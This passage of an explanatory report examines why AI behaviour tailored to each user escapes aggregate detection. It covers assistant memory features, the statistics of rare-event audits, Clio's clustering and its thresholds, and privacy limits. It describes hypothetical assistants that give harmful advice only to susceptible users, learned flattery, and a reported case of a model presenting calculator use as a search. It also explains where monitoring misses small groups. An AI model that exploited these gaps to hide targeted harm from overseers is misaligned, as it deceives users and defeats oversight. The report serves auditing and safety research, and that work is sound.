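# How AI behavior tailored to each user escapes detection methods that look for repeated patterns

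## What aggregate detection is and how tailoring undermines it

Aggregate detection means finding harmful behavior from patterns across many conversations, accounts or reports. Social networks, email providers, outside researchers and companies that run AI assistants rely on it because nobody can read everything that passes through a large service, and a single case is often ambiguous. For example, an email that urges a pensioner to move her savings may really come from her bank, but it almost certainly doesn't if accounts opened on the same afternoon sent four hundred copies of it.

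Most aggregate detection uses four methods. First, analysts cluster conversation logs. Software converts each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, then gathers neighboring conversations into groups that a person can review. Anthropic's Clio does this for conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. Second, companies count user reports and investigate when many complaints describe the same thing. Third, platforms run coordination detectors, which link accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, such as accounts that post the same sentences within the same minute. Fourth, auditors send a system a few thousand test requests, or sample its real answers, and work out how often, on average, it refuses or gets things wrong and whether those rates differ between groups of users.

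Aggregate detection depends on harm repeating in a recognizable form. Clustering requires several similar cases, complaints can be counted together only if they fit the same category, and an average changes only if enough of the individual answers change.

Per-user tailoring makes that assumption less reliable. The term covers any change in an AI system's output based on information the system has or infers about the person it addresses. Examples include a fraudster's tool that writes a different letter to every target and an assistant that leaves meat out of a vegetarian's meal plan.

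### How an assistant comes to tailor its answers

The simplest source of information about a user is the conversation itself. When a user mentions a job or an illness, the AI takes account of it in later answers. Spelling, dialect and vocabulary also carry information, even when the user doesn't volunteer any.

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Its apparent memory is mostly text that the surrounding software stores and later gives to the model along with the new question. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a small version of this system for testing. The software adds a user profile to the prompt, with ten attributes such as age, profession, health and preferences. It then determines whether the question calls for past conversations. If so, it compares the question's embedding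 with those of the stored passages, using the cosine of the angle between them, and inserts the three closest passages before the question. So two people who type identical words can send the model quite different inputs without seeing the difference.

This user context, meaning everything about the user that the system can draw on, grew a good deal in 2026. OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories in April 2024, mostly notes that users asked it to keep. In April 2025, the company added a background process that gathers details from past chats without any request. In June 2026, it began to release a much larger version of that process, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, starting with paying users in the United States. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, on OpenAI's own tests, recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and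 adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources shown beneath a personalized answer may leave out some of what shaped it, and they disappear when the user shares the conversation by link. A researcher investigating a complaint through a shared link therefore reads the answer without the context that helped produce it.

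In January 2026 Google also launched Personal Intelligence, which connects its assistant Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) describe these connections as off by default. In February Google began extending recall of past chats to free users everywhere except Europe, 9to5Google (2026) reported. By November Gemini could show users a summary of what it held about them, under headings for background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Google officially limited the summary to adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account abroad. Later that month Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*, announced that users could also connect Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to AI Mode,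 the conversational form of Google Search.

Anthropic chose different defaults. Memory reached all Claude users, free and paying, in March 2026, according to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It*, and it is on by default for individual plans. Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists subjects that Claude does not store unless the user opts in, including health, race, religion, politics and gender identity. This restricts what carries over between chats, but an answer can still reflect what the user has written in the current one.

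Assistants can also act on information that nobody told them. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, give the example of a shopping assistant that infers a sensitive life event from searches and purchases. They do not treat such inference as a fault in itself, since personalization consists largely of guessing what people want. They worry that a personalized assistant can pass a privacy test on every component and still expose private information once the components work together. The argument also applies to other harms, because a test of the bare model, with no profile or memory attached, does not examine the system that a user with memory switched on actually uses.

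Training also tailors behavior, but more slowly. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the setting that allows this on. If a company's training also rewards answers that users approve of, a model can learn which answers please which people without anyone writing a rule for it.

Most tailoring is useful. In OpenAI's demonstration, a diver asks what to buy so that an underwater flash will set its own exposure. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the diver to check what fits. With memory, it names a part for the diver's own camera and housing, and warns that probably no single trigger will work with both of the diver's flash models. OpenAI picked the example to advertise the feature, but it is a fair one. The two answers share little text, and the tailored one is plainly better. A difference between users'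 answers is therefore not enough to show that something is wrong, and a detector that flagged every difference would constantly flag harmless tailoring.

Context can also make answers worse. Wang and colleagues gave 13 models questions with and without a user profile and retrieved memories, across 3,000 test cases. An LLM judge, a language model that rates or classifies another model's output, did part of the scoring on a scale of 1 to 5. With user context, performance worsened by an average of 45.9% on bringing in irrelevant personal details, 41.7% on narrowing the range of options and 61.7% on agreeing too readily with the user. These are large effects, but the researchers deliberately included past conversations close in topic to the question to provoke such errors, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

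### Three ways for the pattern to disappear

Suppose an assistant steers people toward an overpriced supplement. It tells a runner that the pills protect the knees, and a tired parent that they improve sleep. An analyst who clusters conversations by topic would find one under sport and the other under parenting, and the two customers' complaints might not resemble each other either. Collecting more conversations may only add more pretexts. Comparing a detail that the tailoring doesn't change, in this case the product's name, helps.

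Harm can also be too rare to notice in aggregate, even if it looks the same every time. For example, an assistant might tell people they can stop taking a prescribed medicine, but say this only to those who have complained in earlier chats about both the side effects and the doctor. Few conversations would meet that condition, so a modest random sample of logs would probably include none of them, and a tool that discards small groups would discard this one. More data does help in this case, so a provider with complete logs is much better placed to find the harm than a researcher with a sample.

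The third problem is harm that occurs only with users unlike the auditor. For example, a tester might open a new account, ask in careful standard English what salary to request for a nursing job, and get a sensible answer. A nurse might ask the same question and get a lower figure because the assistant has stored in memory that she arrived in the country last year. This could happen to many nurses in nearly the same words, so the harm need not be rare or disguised. But the tester's account never meets the condition that triggers it. The auditor needs to test with different accounts, because ten thousand more requests from the same one would not reveal the harm.

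The three problems can occur together. A model might give harmful advice only to users on whom a harmful strategy works, such as people who reward bad advice with approval. An investigator faces all three problems if such users are few, the advice varies with each one's circumstances, and no tester behaves as they do.

### Where harmful tailoring comes from

Tailored harm has different sources, and the source largely determines where the evidence ends up. The most familiar source is a person misusing AI. If a swindler asks an assistant for two hundred personal letters, the company that runs the assistant has two hundred requests from one account or a handful of accounts. The letters are spread across the recipients' email providers and may have nothing obvious in common, so those providers lack the company's evidence of repetition. If the swindler runs a model on his own computer, no company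 has a record of the requests.

When a model learns harmful targeting in training, the people harmed are the assistant's own users, who have ordinary accounts and ordinary reasons for using it, so there is no swindler's account to find. Training that rewards approval can produce this behavior when some users approve of bad advice. The model learns to give those users bad advice and to behave well with everyone else, as researchers have shown in a training experiment with simulated users. The evidence is in the conversations and in what happens to people afterwards, but users who liked the advice have little reason to report it.

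Differences in treatment can also be unintended, arising even though nobody meant harm and training did not reward it. Wang and colleagues looked for these by combining 50 invented users with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each combination, they listed the options useful to that person, then measured whether answers left out a useful option more often for people with a given attribute, such as a certain age or economic status, than for people without it. Every answer in such a test can be reasonable on its own. For example, if a career adviser suggests five good jobs to one client and also mentions a sixth to others, the omission shows only when somebody compares the advice.

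The line between learned targeting and unintended difference is blurry. An assistant that flatters users who like flattery may have learned to do so because training rewarded it, or because its training text contained many people doing the same. An investigator may be unable to tell which from a log of answers alone, although the remedy could well depend on the cause.

### Rare harm among a billion users

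OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and ПРАЙМ repeated the figure the same day in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). A harm affecting one in 100,000 of those users would reach 12,000 people. It would be serious but practically invisible in an average.

Three rates describe how well a detector would work on the harmful behavior. The base rate is the share of conversations, messages or users that involve this behavior, here 0.001% of users. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

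A detector that checks each user once, with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 10,800 of the 12,000 people affected. It would also flag about 12 million unaffected people, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Even for half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000, with no loss in detection.

Investigators often wait until several flags point to the same problem, because flags caused by random errors seldom match, while those caused by repeated harm usually do. When the harm is tailored to each user, the true flags may not match either.

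## How much repetition a statistical detector needs

Matching flags are useful only if the investigator's data contain enough harmful conversations to produce several flags. The sample size needed depends on how often the harm occurs, and even more on whether the investigator knows which users to look at. In one simple case, knowing the users reduces it from about 22,000 conversations to about 24.

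### The chance of seeing a rare behavior

Suppose a harmful behavior occurs in a share p of conversations, and an investigator draws n conversations at random. Each is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing at least one harmful conversation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behavior occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, a sample of 10,000 has just under a 10% chance of including it at least once. The chance is still only 63% for a sample of 100,000, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000 conversations.

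The formula also gives an upper limit on the rate of harm, p, when none of the n conversations sampled contains any. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the sample would have contained at least one case more than 95% of the time. So 3,000 clean conversations rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower rates.

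These figures hold only if the conversations are independent, and conversations with the same person are not. Suppose the harm affects 1 in 100,000 users, in every conversation they have, and the 300,000 sampled conversations come from 30,000 people. The chance that the sample includes anyone affected is then 26%, because it is effectively a sample of 30,000 users. For detecting tailored harm, the number of different users sampled usually matters more than the number of conversations.

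Reviewers also have to recognize the harmful conversation when they read it. If they recognize half of the cases they read, the 300,000 becomes 600,000, and that doesn't account for the harmless conversations they flag by mistake. Even when they do recognize a case, one odd answer rarely convinces anyone that a model has a new problem.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how common a new kind of misbehavior must be for OpenAI's audits of live traffic to find it reliably. They assumed that an audit would notice any behavior that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled answers. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehavior and a 5% total risk of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. Under these assumptions, a behavior has to occur in about 2.86 of every 100,000 answers, which is an average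 of 20 appearances per sample. An average of ten would not be enough, because the behavior would often appear fewer than ten times by chance.

Tailoring undermines the assumption that the audit notices anything that appears ten times. If a behavior appears 20 times in 700,000 answers, spread evenly over 50 pretexts, each pretext appears 0.4 times on average. A reviewer who doesn't notice what the pretexts have in common sees 20 unrelated oddities.

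The limit is somewhat lower for kinds of misbehavior that the company already tracks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts it at about 1 in 200,000 messages, presumably because a grader written for a known problem can count cases without anyone first having to discover the category. Some real problems occur at rates close to this limit. In live traffic from GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI released in March 2026, Williams and colleagues measured disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 answers and extremist content in 4.6, compared with 63.4 for harassment.

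### How a small group gets lost in an average

Often the investigator already has a measure of harmful advice and wants to know whether a new version of the assistant gives more of it. Suppose the old version gave harmful advice in 5% of conversations, whoever the user was. The new version does the same for 98% of users. For the other 2%, the susceptible users on whom bad advice works, the rate is 35%. If both groups talk to the assistant equally often, the overall rate is

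0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 35% = 5.6%

A sevenfold increase for the people affected has moved the average by 0.6 percentage points.

The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of conversations needed from each version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 if the investigator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions don't differ (5% significance), and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Distinguishing 5% from 5.6% requires an n of about 22,000. If the investigator can pick out the susceptible users and compare 5% with 35% directly, n is about 24. The formula slightly underestimates n for such small samples, and a standard correction raises the 24 to about 30, which is still far below 22,000.

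The gap is so wide because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference between the rates. Mixing the susceptible users with everyone else makes the difference 50 times smaller, which by itself would multiply the sample by 2,500. The actual factor is about 900 because rates near 5% fluctuate less than rates near 35%. If only 0.2% of users were susceptible, the average would rise from 5% to 5.06%, and the investigator would need about 2.1 million conversations from each version.

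A company with complete logs can easily compare 22,000 conversations, or even 2 million if software does the grading, but an outside auditor with a few thousand test requests can't. Even the company would still have to interpret a rise of 0.6 points. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and its successor. Updates to the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model, may explain part of this variation. A small rise in an average has far more innocent explanations than a jump from 5% to 35% in an identifiable group.

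### Searching for the group

An investigator who suspects that some group is affected, but doesn't know which, could test many groups defined by age, topic, dialect, length of stored memory and so on. Testing 10,000 groups at 5% significance would produce about 500 false alarms even if no group were affected. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each group is tested at 0.0005% significance. The chance of any false alarm across all 10,000 tests is then at most 5%.

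Detection is still feasible under the stricter standard because it requires few extra conversations. The standard raises z₁ from 1.96 to about 4.56, which increases the necessary sample from the affected group from 24 to about 90 conversations per version. With a million candidate groups, it would be about 120.

Collecting those conversations can be much harder. A random sample needs about 4,500 conversations to include 90 from a group that makes up 2% of users, and about 900,000 if the group is one user in 10,000. Software that suppresses small groups to protect privacy may remove the group.

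The investigator also needs a recorded feature that identifies the group. In the previous section's example, an assistant tells people to stop a prescribed medicine only if they have complained about both the side effects and the doctor. No list of 10,000 groups built from age, country and topic would contain that group. A feature that matches the group only approximately can still help. If half of the people in a candidate group are susceptible, the group's rate is 20%, and an uncorrected test needs about 72 conversations per version. If only a tenth are susceptible, the rate is 8% and the test needs more than 1,000 per version.

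Some evidence suggests that failures cluster around identifiable features, at least in arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models school math problems in which software varied the names and numbers. On several problems, more than 80% of a model's errors involved a single value. For example, on a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors occurred when the figure for water was 1, often because the model unnecessarily converted the cup of water into teaspoons.

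Kim and colleagues used such patterns to sample more efficiently. Their method draws more problems with the values that seem to cause errors, then gives those results less weight so that the final estimate still describes the full set. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling to get equally precise results. But the problems came from templates with marked slots for names and numbers, so the researchers had a complete list of everything that could vary, which nobody has for users.

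### Scattered users and the detection boundary

Sometimes the investigator has no usable groups but can give every user a score, such as how far the advice they received differs from what most people get. The investigator can scale the scores so that unaffected users average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A few affected users, scattered anywhere in the population, average somewhat higher. How much higher must their average be before anyone can tell that such users exist?

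Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, build on work by the mathematician Yuri Ingster to establish how much repetition a detector needs. They write the affected fraction of n users as n^(−b), with b between 1/2 and 1, so a larger b means fewer affected users. The average score of affected users is √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm and r is between 0 and 1. The highest score among n unaffected users is roughly √(2 log n), or 5.3 for a million users. When r is below 1, the typical affected user therefore scores lower than the highest-scoring unaffected user, so looking only at the highest scores may not be enough.

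The detection boundary is the smallest r at which detection becomes possible:

- for b between 1/2 and 3/4, r must exceed b − 1/2
- for b between 3/4 and 1, r must exceed (1 − √(1 − b))²

Above the boundary, there is a test whose error rates shrink toward zero as the population grows. Below it, every possible test fails, however clever. For a million users the formulas give these values:

| Affected users | b | Smallest r | Standard deviations above the noise |
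|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| 63 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 3.6 |

So 32 affected users in a million are detectable in principle if their scores stand about 2.6 standard deviations above the noise.

A test called higher criticism achieves this. It grew out of a story the statistician John Tukey told his students, in which a young researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many levels. For each threshold in a range, it counts the scores above the threshold, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the usual chance variation. The result is the largest of these values. The investigator doesn't need to know beforehand how many users are affected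 or how strongly.

However, the boundary only describes what is detectable in principle, as populations grow without limit, and Donoho and Jin warn that close to it the necessary numbers can become enormous. Among a million people, for example, chance alone puts about 32 unaffected users above a score of 4, give or take 6. The 32 affected users at 2.6 standard deviations would add only about three, which nobody would notice. If they stood 4 standard deviations out instead, about ten of them would score above 4.5, where chance puts only three or four people, and the excess would usually be visible.

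Larger groups of affected users are easier to detect. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million scores with 1,000 shifted by 2 standard deviations, and the test results were well separated from those with no scores shifted. Even then, the test may establish only that some users are affected. Near the detection boundary, an investigator may be unable to identify those users and so not know which conversations to open.

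All of this assumes that every affected user stands out on the same score, and tailoring can easily make that false. In the earlier example, an assistant sells an overpriced supplement to a runner for his knees and to a tired parent for her sleep. A score for dubious sports advice would pick out the runner but miss the parent. Adding many scores together doesn't solve the problem, because it adds their noise too. A user who stands out by 4 standard deviations on one of 50 independent scores stands out by less than 0.6 on their total. Testing the 50 scores separately is much better, and it loses little statistical power for the same reason that testing many groups does, but affected users still have to stand out on one of them.

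Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived the boundary for a much wider range of score distributions than the normal and showed that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. Extending the theory from one score per user to several is harder. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give equally good tests in that case.

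The investigator also has to know how scores are distributed when nothing is wrong. In their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin applied the method to gene measurements from leukemia patients. The probability of getting so extreme a result by chance was about 0.00005 when they assumed normally distributed scores, but about 0.01, or 200 times higher, when they estimated it by shuffling the real data. Both figures suggest a real signal, but a weaker one might have passed the first check and failed the second. This problem is probably worse for users' scores, because harmless personalization also makes the answers users get differ, and there is no theory of how much.

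### Estimating rare behaviors from small samples

Measuring how often a rare behavior occurs takes far more data than seeing it once. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million plain samples. Since 2025, several research groups have looked for methods that need fewer samples.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst cases in a small test. They start from the fact that a model's answers vary, so each query i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the harmful behavior. If users send n different queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

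1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The sampling formula can also be written without assuming that every conversation carries the same risk. Much of the total risk often comes from a few queries with a high probability of producing the behavior. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases, so they fitted a line to the ten highest in a test and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The misuse they tested included requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals.

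That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but it requires the test queries to come from the same population as the real ones. If susceptible users write in ways the test set doesn't include, the fit will omit their high probabilities and the forecast will be too low.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, with no attempt to trick the model under test. Microsoft's Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Two users who want the same thing can therefore face very different risks, and an auditor who tests one wording learns little about the risk from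 another.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of rare harmful answers by altering the model's internal activity to make those answers common, then weighting each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to produce it. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than they would have needed by repeatedly sampling the unaltered model. The technique needs access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial assistants rarely have.

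Another approach reaches rare events in stages. The researcher finds the most extreme tenth of cases, generates more like them, takes the most extreme tenth of those, and so on. Five such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes about 100,000 samples, against 10 million for plain sampling at similar precision. The paper applies the method to a population in which a small fraction of users try to break a model's safety rules. When that fraction was at least 1 in 1,000, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way. The method also needed labeled examples of successful attacks to score how close other conversations came to them.

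In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used stages to estimate how often commercial models produce extremely long responses, without access to the models' internals. With 1,900 test requests, they estimated that GPT-5.4 passed 20,000 tokens, or word fragments, on 1.3% of prompts. With 3,700 requests, they estimated about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts were strings of tokens drawn from a random distribution, so these aren't rates for real users. In tests on open models, changing that distribution shifted some estimates by a factor of up to 100.

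This approach suits length because length varies by degree, so a search can move from a long answer toward an extremely long one. Advice that turns harmful only when two facts about a user coincide may have no intermediate steps. An answer to someone with only one of the two facts could look normal, which would give the search no signal to continue in that direction.

Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, avoids having to invent a population. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in forecasting how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulated setting didn't match the live one closely enough.

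Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of them, Williams and colleagues made forecasts that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Those forecasts are accurate enough to rank common problems, but a behavior that occurs in 1 in every 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size.

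Even the private data can be too small a sample to catch very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, which would help if someone could identify those conversations in advance.

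## Clustering conversation logs, and why small clusters disappear

Clustering is the usual tool when nobody knows in advance which conversations are risky. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats.

Anthropic still uses the system, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The company has probably replaced the models the system used in 2024, but its 2026 descriptions give the same basic steps.

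### How Clio turns conversations into clusters

Clio takes a random sample of conversations. A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in 2024) reads each one and answers fixed questions about it, such as which language it is in and what the user's overall request was. Each answer records one attribute of the conversation, called a facet. Answers to open-ended questions are at most two sentences long, and the model is instructed to leave personal details and all proper nouns out of them.

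An embedding model then converts each summary of a request into 768 numbers, and the k-means algorithm divides the summaries into k clusters, where the analyst chooses k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centers, assigns each summary to the nearest one, and moves each center to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each cluster. It compares 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster with 50 from just outside it, so that the description shows how the cluster differs. A run can produce thousands of clusters, so the model also sorts them into broader categories. An analyst can start from a broad category, such as writing assistance, and work down to a specific cluster, such as help with a dark comedy.

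Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, of which $45 was for the first step. That is about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, so expense is not the main reason rare harm goes unnoticed.

To test accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio clustered the chats, then matched the clusters to the list of topics. This put 94% of chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 chats about concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute some of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing such material, which lowered the quality of the test chats. Both tests used broad topics with about a thousand chats each, so they don't show whether Clio would detect a topic with only five.

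### Abuse that no single conversation reveals

Clio can find abuse that nobody would recognize from one conversation. In one case, it produced a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Marketers often ask for such keywords, and none of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. But when staff investigated the accounts, they found an automated network producing search-engine spam and removed it.

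In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't generally ban anyone for a single violation of its rule against such content, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. A third investigation began with heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Several of these attempts used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. Clio grouped them anyway, because it compares short summaries rather than the users' own words. For example, "give me forty search terms for garden sheds" and "what would people type to find a shed shop?" lead to nearly the same summary.

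So rewording does little to hide a campaign from Clio if the requests stay the same in substance, but tailoring can change the substance. In the earlier example of an assistant that sells an overpriced supplement, the runner's conversation is about knees and the tired parent's is about sleep. The product's name would connect them, but the summary prompt excludes proper nouns, so the name should be gone before clustering. An investigator could add a question about whether the assistant recommended a supplement, but would first have to suspect that it did.

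### How small groups disappear

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, even those with potentially serious consequences, such as an isolated case of extreme misuse. This is partly because of how Clio clusters conversations.

K-means puts every conversation into some cluster, so five unusual conversations join the nearest large group unless one of the k centers happens to settle near them. Suppose an assistant tells five users to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and their conversations end up in a cluster of 1,000 about side effects. The chance that the 50 randomly chosen summaries include any of the five is about 23%. Even if one is included, the prompt's instructions are to choose a name that fits most of the summaries.

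A larger k would produce smaller, more specific clusters. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret, because anyone who knew them could estimate how much coordinated activity could occur without forming its own cluster. Outsiders know that Clio has a minimum size for this, but not whether it is closer to twenty conversations or two thousand.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists further sources of error. Claude may describe the same behavior in different ways, which splits it across several clusters, while a small topic may be grouped with unrelated ones. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic, so bad medical advice near the end of a long chat about holiday plans might not show up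 in the results.

Filtering the conversations first helps because it can make a rare behavior far more common in the data. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to American politics or voting, then ran Clio on those alone. It did much the same after releasing a model that could operate a computer. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai are specifically about elections or voting, so keeping only these would make election-related abuse roughly 200 times as common. But filtering works only if the investigator knows which subject to filter for, and a model that misleads susceptible users may do so on any subject.

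Asking the same yes-or-no question about every conversation is better than clustering for counting rare cases. In the midterms analysis, which covered 250,000 conversations from one week, requests that violated Anthropic's election rules appeared in about 0.002%. That is about five conversations, or fewer if the percentage refers only to American ones. Five cases would never form a cluster, but a yes-or-no question can still count them. The rate is still rough, since a count of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a third of the estimate to more than twice as high.

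### Research runs and safety runs

When Anthropic uses Clio for research or publication, it also applies cluster thresholds, the minimum numbers of accounts and conversations a cluster must contain to be reported. A cluster must meet both, so a thousand conversations from one account would not qualify. Anthropic discards clusters that fall short or merges them with others. Claude then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

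Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic's safety runs, unlike its research runs, switch off both the thresholds and the final privacy check. Staff can trace the results to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorized employees can see them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* likewise describes the safety tool as a different version of Clio. Anthropic may therefore be able to see small groups that don't appear in its published analyses. If a swindler used one account to write two hundred letters, a research run would discard that cluster, but a safety run could show it and lead staff to the account.

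Switching off the thresholds does not undo the clustering, though. The five conversations about stopping a medicine would still be in a cluster of 1,000 with a harmless-sounding name, so authorized staff could open them but would have no particular reason to.

Outside researchers receive only the version with thresholds. Anthropic gave the pilot's results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who could not identify any users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially". This should improve privacy, but it will also remove more small groups from the data outsiders can study. When research runs reveal violations of its rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team, but that data presumably leaves out violations in discarded clusters.

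### What users ask for and how the assistant treats them

Harmful answers can go unnoticed even in a large cluster, because Clio usually groups conversations by what the user wanted, and a summary of the request may not mention the answer.

The nurse in the first section asks what salary to request and gets a low figure because the assistant remembers that she arrived in the country last year. Her conversation would probably join a cluster on salary negotiation, along with those of nurses who got a higher figure. The cluster could pass every threshold and have an accurate name without giving any sign of a problem.

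Clio can also use Claude to rate how concerning each conversation is, from 1 to 5. On 200 conversations, its ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.84), and Anthropic has used them to check its safety classifiers. But the examples that define the scale include a heated political debate, thoughts of self-harm and threats of violence. None involves an assistant giving poor advice to a polite user, so a model following them might well rate such a conversation 1.

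Investigators can ask about the assistant's behavior instead. In the 2026 pilot, outside researchers wrote their own questions, and Anthropic gives the example of whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. The Oxford team found that people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. An analyst could combine such questions with clusters of requests. For example, among people asking about side effects, the analyst could check how often the assistant suggested stopping the medicine and what those people had told it about themselves.

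The answers would need careful checking. Clio's published accuracy figures apply to topics, and the 2024 paper did not validate questions about the model's behavior or users' feelings. Claude also tends to find fault when asked to look for it. If a question doesn't allow "none" as an answer, Claude will name a problem in every conversation, and ordinary agreement with a user may end up in a cluster labeled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld the results of one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the clusters misleading. Outside researchers can't easily catch such errors because they never see the conversations.

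### How differential privacy limits detection

Clio's thresholds come with no formal guarantee about how much a published cluster can reveal about one person. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical histories in up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted. Anthropic told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access, but the researchers doubt this will be enough without a formal guarantee.

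The standard formal guarantee is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one record barely changes what a report is likely to contain. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let E be any set of possible reports. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such choice,

P(report from D is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(report from D′ is in E) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The δ is an allowance for exceptions, often around one in a million. Methods usually meet the condition by adding random noise to counts.

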